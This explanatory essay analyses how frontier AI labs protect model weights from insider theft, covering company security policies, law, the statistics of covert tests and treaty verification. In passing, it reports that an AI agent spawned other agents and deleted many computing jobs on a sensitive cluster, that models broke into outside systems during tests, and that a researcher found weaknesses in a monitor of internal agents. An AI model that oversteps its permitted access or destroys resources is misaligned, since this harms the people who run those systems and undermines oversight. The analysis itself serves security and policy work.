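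In October 2024, Anthropic described its non-binding plans for ASL-3, which now covers its strongest models. The plans included an insider-threat programme, sweeps of its premises for intruders and listening devices, decoy weights to detect snooping, and tests in which staff or contractors would play attackers trying to enter the buildings (Anthropic, 2026). At that time, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for the first time, with Claude Opus 4.

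Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, so the term includes a clumsy engineer who can request an hour on the machines that process the weights but excludes a trained spy in the sales department. Under ASL-3, Anthropic therefore promises protection against employees who would first have to get access, but makes no promise about those who already have it.

The exclusion also leaves it unclear who counts as an insider at a cloud provider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, points out that the policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies run Claude in their own data centres. Very few of their employees have permission to read the weights, but many more technicians have access to the machines, which is the kind of access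 the definition concerns. Anthropic has promised to withstand these technicians unless they count as insiders, in which case the exclusion covers a large group of people it never hired.

Later versions kept the exclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic named physical attacks as one of six threat categories, but none of the ten controls it listed concerns guards, searches or storage media. The exclusion was still there in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report. Anthropic added that no leading developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers. It expected stopping them to get harder, partly because new computing sites come from providers with uneven security, and partly because theft becomes more attractive as the company closes off other ways to misuse its models. It again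 listed ten controls and redacted caveats on six, without identifying which.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that a security drive begun in April had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It gave no figures from before or after. Cutting standing access helps because a thief then has to make a request that somebody may refuse. But a person who can still request access remains a sophisticated insider under the definition, so the excluded group may not have shrunk.

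Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, recommends a much stricter standard for the industry. Once AI can automate AI research, developers should restrict even insiders "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. At that stage, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for, among other things, worrying behaviour by staff.

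The other companies have published less detail about insiders, so their promises are harder to compare:

- **OpenAI** accepts in its Preparedness Framework that a model with "Critical" capabilities needs extra security during development, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, quotes that rule and complains that the details of the extra measures are vague or missing.
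- **Google DeepMind** tied its September 2025 framework to RAND's scale. It recommended roughly SL2 for a model that gives serious help with biological weapons, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that automates it. By RAND's definition SL2 does not defend against insiders, so the recommended level covers them only from the second of these thresholds.
- **Meta**, in its February 2025 framework, promised to limit access to a "Critical" model to a small number of experts, with protection against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.
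- **xAI** stated in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. An employee acting alone is a non-state actor, so the claim covers insiders if read literally. In the same month xAI sued Xuechen Li for allegedly copying confidential files.

Of the five companies, only Anthropic openly excludes most of the people who could copy the weights from the threats it claims to stop. This may reflect greater candor rather than weaker protection, since the other companies' wording does not show that they can stop such people.

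### Outside estimates of the level reached

Independent estimates put the industry around the middle of RAND's scale. In May 2025 Thiergart judged that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. She called this her own estimate, since companies do not publish their levels. She leads work with their security staff, so she probably knows more than most outsiders, but nobody can check her reasoning. She also said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops.

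A year or so later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the industry at roughly SL3. It credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, and with partial progress on another, upload limits, which Anthropic enforces through the network but not yet through hardware. The SL3 estimate relies heavily on what companies have published about themselves.

Neither estimate separates insiders from hackers, although RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop both. A company that excludes everyone who can request access to the machines from its security claim is not claiming SL3 against insiders, even if it defends well against criminal gangs. An average also hides the weakest part of the defence, which a thief would target.

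### What the law requires

European law is the most specific. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. They agree to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, to raise an alert if somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device, and to run background checks on people who could get access. They also agree to restrict entry to data centres and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices.

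The code covers tests of these measures, including attempts by trusted testers to defeat the physical access controls and periodic tests of staff integrity. But a company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives, and it chooses its own security goal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance some other way.

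California's SB 53 is looser and sets no minimum level of security. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Companies may redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

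SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If an engineer sold a model to a foreign government and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it under that definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers.

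None of these laws provides for routine visits to the buildings. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary through its source code, and it has been able to fine companies since August 2026. These powers concern access to the model more than to the server room. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it. No regulator appears to have published an inspection of a leading AI company's doors, searches or staff screening.

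Even existing duties can be hard to trace to a responsible person. When Carlucci and colleagues mapped the public record for a typical leading developer, they found four important tasks with no named person or body in charge. One was reporting incidents. Another was assessing catastrophic risk and sending the government quarterly summaries, which the law now requires. The companies may well have assigned these tasks internally, but a regulator or journalist would not know whom to ask about them.

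### Why a stocktake does not reveal a theft

Nuclear inspectors can detect some thefts by counting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks each country to declare its uranium and plutonium, then checks the declaration by weighing and measuring the material. If a plant starts the month with 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, receives 100 and ships 80, it should have 520. If inspectors find only 495, 25 kilograms are missing, about the amount the agency considers enough for one bomb.

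The same count would not reveal that weights had been stolen. If a company has three registered copies of a model and an insider makes a fourth, inspectors will still find three and can verify that all three are complete and unaltered. A register of copies, as in the European code, helps staff find forgotten tapes and notice missing drives, but it won't include a copy that a thief made and never registered.

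Inspectors therefore have to look for evidence of the copying, mainly in logs, and a log covers only the routes that somebody decided to record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic left a safeguard off from May 2025 to April 2026 for contractors who rate its models. According to the article's reading of the company's report, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anyone who checked that record during those eleven months would have found it empty, whether or not anyone had misused the models. Because Anthropic had kept the chats, it could search them later, and it found no worrying misuse.

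In another case from the same report, an employee whose AI use was not logged ran an AI agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Copying a weights file deletes nothing, so a thief using the same unlogged route would not have left missing jobs for staff to notice.

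Rep. Casar's office raised a similar concern in a letter to Anthropic, which disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The office noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic did not begin reviewing its records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. This is a recent case of a leading company having relevant records that nobody had examined, although it was not a theft of weights and the tests ran in an outside contractor's environment.

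A year without an alarm is better evidence that nobody stole the weights if the company detects most thefts. Suppose the chance of a theft in a given year is 10 per cent. If the company detects 90 per cent of thefts, a year without an alarm lowers the probability that one occurred to about 1 per cent. If it detects 30 per cent, the probability falls only to about 7 per cent. Companies do not publish their detection rates, and probably do not know them, so outsiders cannot tell how much the statement "we have found no evidence of theft" should reassure them.

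### What each kind of test can show

An audit of documents is the easiest test. Anthropic has tried to align its security programme with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which involve outside auditors checking a company's controls. These standards touch on people and buildings. The 2022 edition of ISO 27001 lists 93 controls, of which eight concern people, including screening, and 14 are physical. But a company can leave out controls it judges irrelevant, and the public usually sees only the certificate. SOC 2 reports contain more detail, but companies normally share them only with customers who agree to keep them confidential.

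The standards also give auditors little guidance on AI. The Foundation for American Innovation found that they do not adequately cover training checkpoints, and that the industry lacks a common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft. Data centre operators have to improvise controls "without a consistent, proven basis for assurance". An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules, but has no accepted benchmark for judging whether those rules would stop an insider.

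Practice can also fall far short of written rules, as the Pentagon's inspector general found with the National Security Agency's two-person controls. An inspector on site can try a door, look for unlocked racks and ask a guard what he would do about a drive in somebody's pocket. But the visit covers only one day, and a company that knows the date can put its best guards on shift. Inspectors also need screening because they learn where the weaknesses are.

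An inspector can put a numbered, tamper-evident seal on a rack or an unused port and check months later whether anyone has opened it. The IAEA relies heavily on seals and cameras between visits. But a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined more than 200 types of seal and found that a prepared attacker could defeat all of them. Even a perfect seal shows only that nobody opened the rack or port, so it wouldn't reveal a custodian misusing an approved machine to write an extra drive.

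Staged thefts test the whole defence at once. Trusted testers can try to move a harmless file as large as the real weights without telling the staff who are supposed to notice. This measures how long detection takes, which no audit of documents can do. Network attempts are easier to repeat because software can run many of them, and inspectors can measure the upload limit directly. Attempts to carry a dummy drive past the guards need a person each time, so they are slower and fewer.

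A small number of tests limits what the results can prove. If guards miss a proportion p of drives, the chance that they catch every drive in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. If they do catch every drive, the highest miss rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent.

| Covert tests, all caught | Miss rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 26% |
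| 30 | Up to 10% |
| 60 | Up to 5% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |
| 3,000 | Up to 0.1% |

A company that runs 60 tests without a miss can claim a miss rate below about 5 per cent. If the guards miss one of the 60, the limit rises to nearly 8 per cent. At one test a week, 60 tests take almost 14 months. The 300 needed to lower the limit to 1 per cent take nearly six years, by which time many of the guards will have left.

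A perfect record over 60 tests does not rule out guards who miss 5 per cent of drives. In the earlier example, such guards had about a 40 per cent chance of letting at least one of ten recruits through.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real thefts. Sixty attempts at the main entrance on weekday afternoons don't show how well guards search at the loading bay at night. A guard who has just caught one tester will search more carefully for a while, and so is more likely to catch the next tester than a real thief. The result also applies only to people about as skilled as the testers. The auditors who beat US airport checkpoints in 2015 had no special training, and an officer trained for months by an intelligence service would presumably do better.

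A company can mislead outsiders with honest tests if it chooses which results to publish. Guards with a true miss rate of 5 per cent have about a 5 per cent chance of passing every test in a series of 60. But if the company runs ten such series, the chance of at least one perfect series is about 38 per cent. An outside reviewer should therefore know in advance how many tests the company plans, and see all the results.

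### Who certifies a private secure facility

Under the SL5 draft standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a facility meets the requirements. For a SCIF, the kind of secure room the draft's building rules are based on, a government official makes that decision. A security officer who reports to the chief executive may find it hard to reject a building that cost billions and has customers waiting. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation".

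The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency already inspects private contractors that hold classified information. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, is available on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and Anthropic says that all Claude Gov users have at least a Secret clearance and work on accredited networks. But the weights of models built for public use are not normally classified, so the agency has no automatic reason to inspect the main training sites. Congress could give it one, or companies could invite it in. Inspections by a separate private firm would be quicker to arrange, but a firm that depends on AI companies for its income has some of the same incentives as the security officer.

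Private screening of staff is even harder to certify than a building, because an inspector cannot see a change of loyalty. A company can show that it interviewed every custodian's references and repeated the checks on time, but if it rejected no one, the applicants might have been excellent or the interviewers careless. Testers can apply for jobs under invented identities to measure how well the company catches false histories like those of the North Korean IT workers. Such tests would reveal little about someone who applied honestly and changed sides years later, as most of the known American spies did. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5 and invite evidence from organisations that have tried it.

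Outsiders have so far tested the models and their monitoring much more than the buildings and staff. In early 2026, a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. No equivalent test of a leading company's door searches or insider-threat programme appears to have been published, though auditors and hired testers may have examined these privately.

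Anthropic's policy provides for broader outside reviews, in which reviewers receive an almost unredacted risk report and publish their disagreements. Anthropic must hold one if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 it must also hold one, in public or in private, whenever the trust that oversees part of the company's governance asks for it. Reviewers must have experience testing AI for dangerous abilities and tendencies. That experience qualifies them to judge a model, but they may never have inspected a vault or run a counterintelligence team. The company can split a review among several specialists, so it could add someone with that security experience. A separate yearly review checks only whether the company followed its own procedures.

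### Agreements between states

A government that signs a treaty on AI would have to verify the behaviour of a rival that may be trying to deceive it. Most proposals deal with this by counting chips instead of weights. Chips resemble uranium in the ways that matter to an inspector, because few factories can make the best ones, they can be counted, and each can be in only one place at a time.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential method for checking whether developers follow rules on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the snapshots came from a declared training run that followed the rules. The method is meant to catch large, forbidden training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks. In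 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues proposed several overlapping layers of verification, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Some layers use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They cautioned that much of the technology still had to be built and tested.

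These methods are much better at detecting a hidden training run than a hidden copy of a finished model. A copy on a drive in a safe uses no AI chips, and running it would take far fewer than training. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, the usual number in one server, have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, just enough to load the 1-terabyte model from the earlier examples. Such a server draws around 10 kilowatts, too little to stand out in satellite images or electricity records among a country's ordinary computers. Counting chips could stop a state from running the hidden model for millions of users or training a much larger successor if nearly all of its chips were counted, but it could not stop a small team from using the model for weapons research, for example.

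For the same reason, no inspector could confirm that a state had deleted a model. South Africa gave up its six nuclear weapons around 1990, and IAEA inspectors later checked its records against the uranium that remained, but no measurement could have proved that nobody had kept a copy of the drawings. Model weights can be copied like drawings, but they are also most of what a state needs to use the model. A treaty could still require deletion, but the other side would have to rely on spies, defectors and whistleblowers to find out about a secret copy. Insiders, whom companies treat as a theft risk, would be among the few people able to expose a violation.

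### Secrecy and the need for evidence

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A door search works partly because the thief doesn't know when and how the guards look. This differs from cryptography, where experts generally prefer published designs because a sound system remains safe as long as the key is secret. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company withheld specific weaknesses in its agent monitoring to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

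The public cannot tell whether a redacted caveat is minor or makes the control nearly useless. A company under commercial pressure can also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. US airport security has the same problem. The public knows the 2015 miss rate only because somebody leaked it, and the 2017 results are classified, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the screeners improved.

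One compromise is to give a few people the full evidence and let them publish only their conclusions. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure a nuclear warhead behind an "information barrier" and show the inspector only a pass or a fail. An outside reviewer can similarly read an unredacted security report and publish only a verdict, provided the company cannot veto it. Anthropic also promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. This is a useful check on the company's honesty, but it also reveals weak points to at least 200 potential insiders.

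A company could publish how many people can copy its weights, when an independent inspector last examined its buildings, and how many covert carry-out tests it ran in a year. These facts would help outsiders a great deal and be of very little use to a thief. The company could also release the number of tests its guards failed to catch, once it had fixed the cause. Withholding a poor result for a few months protects the company while it retrains its guards, but after years of delay the secrecy mainly protects the people responsible for the guards.
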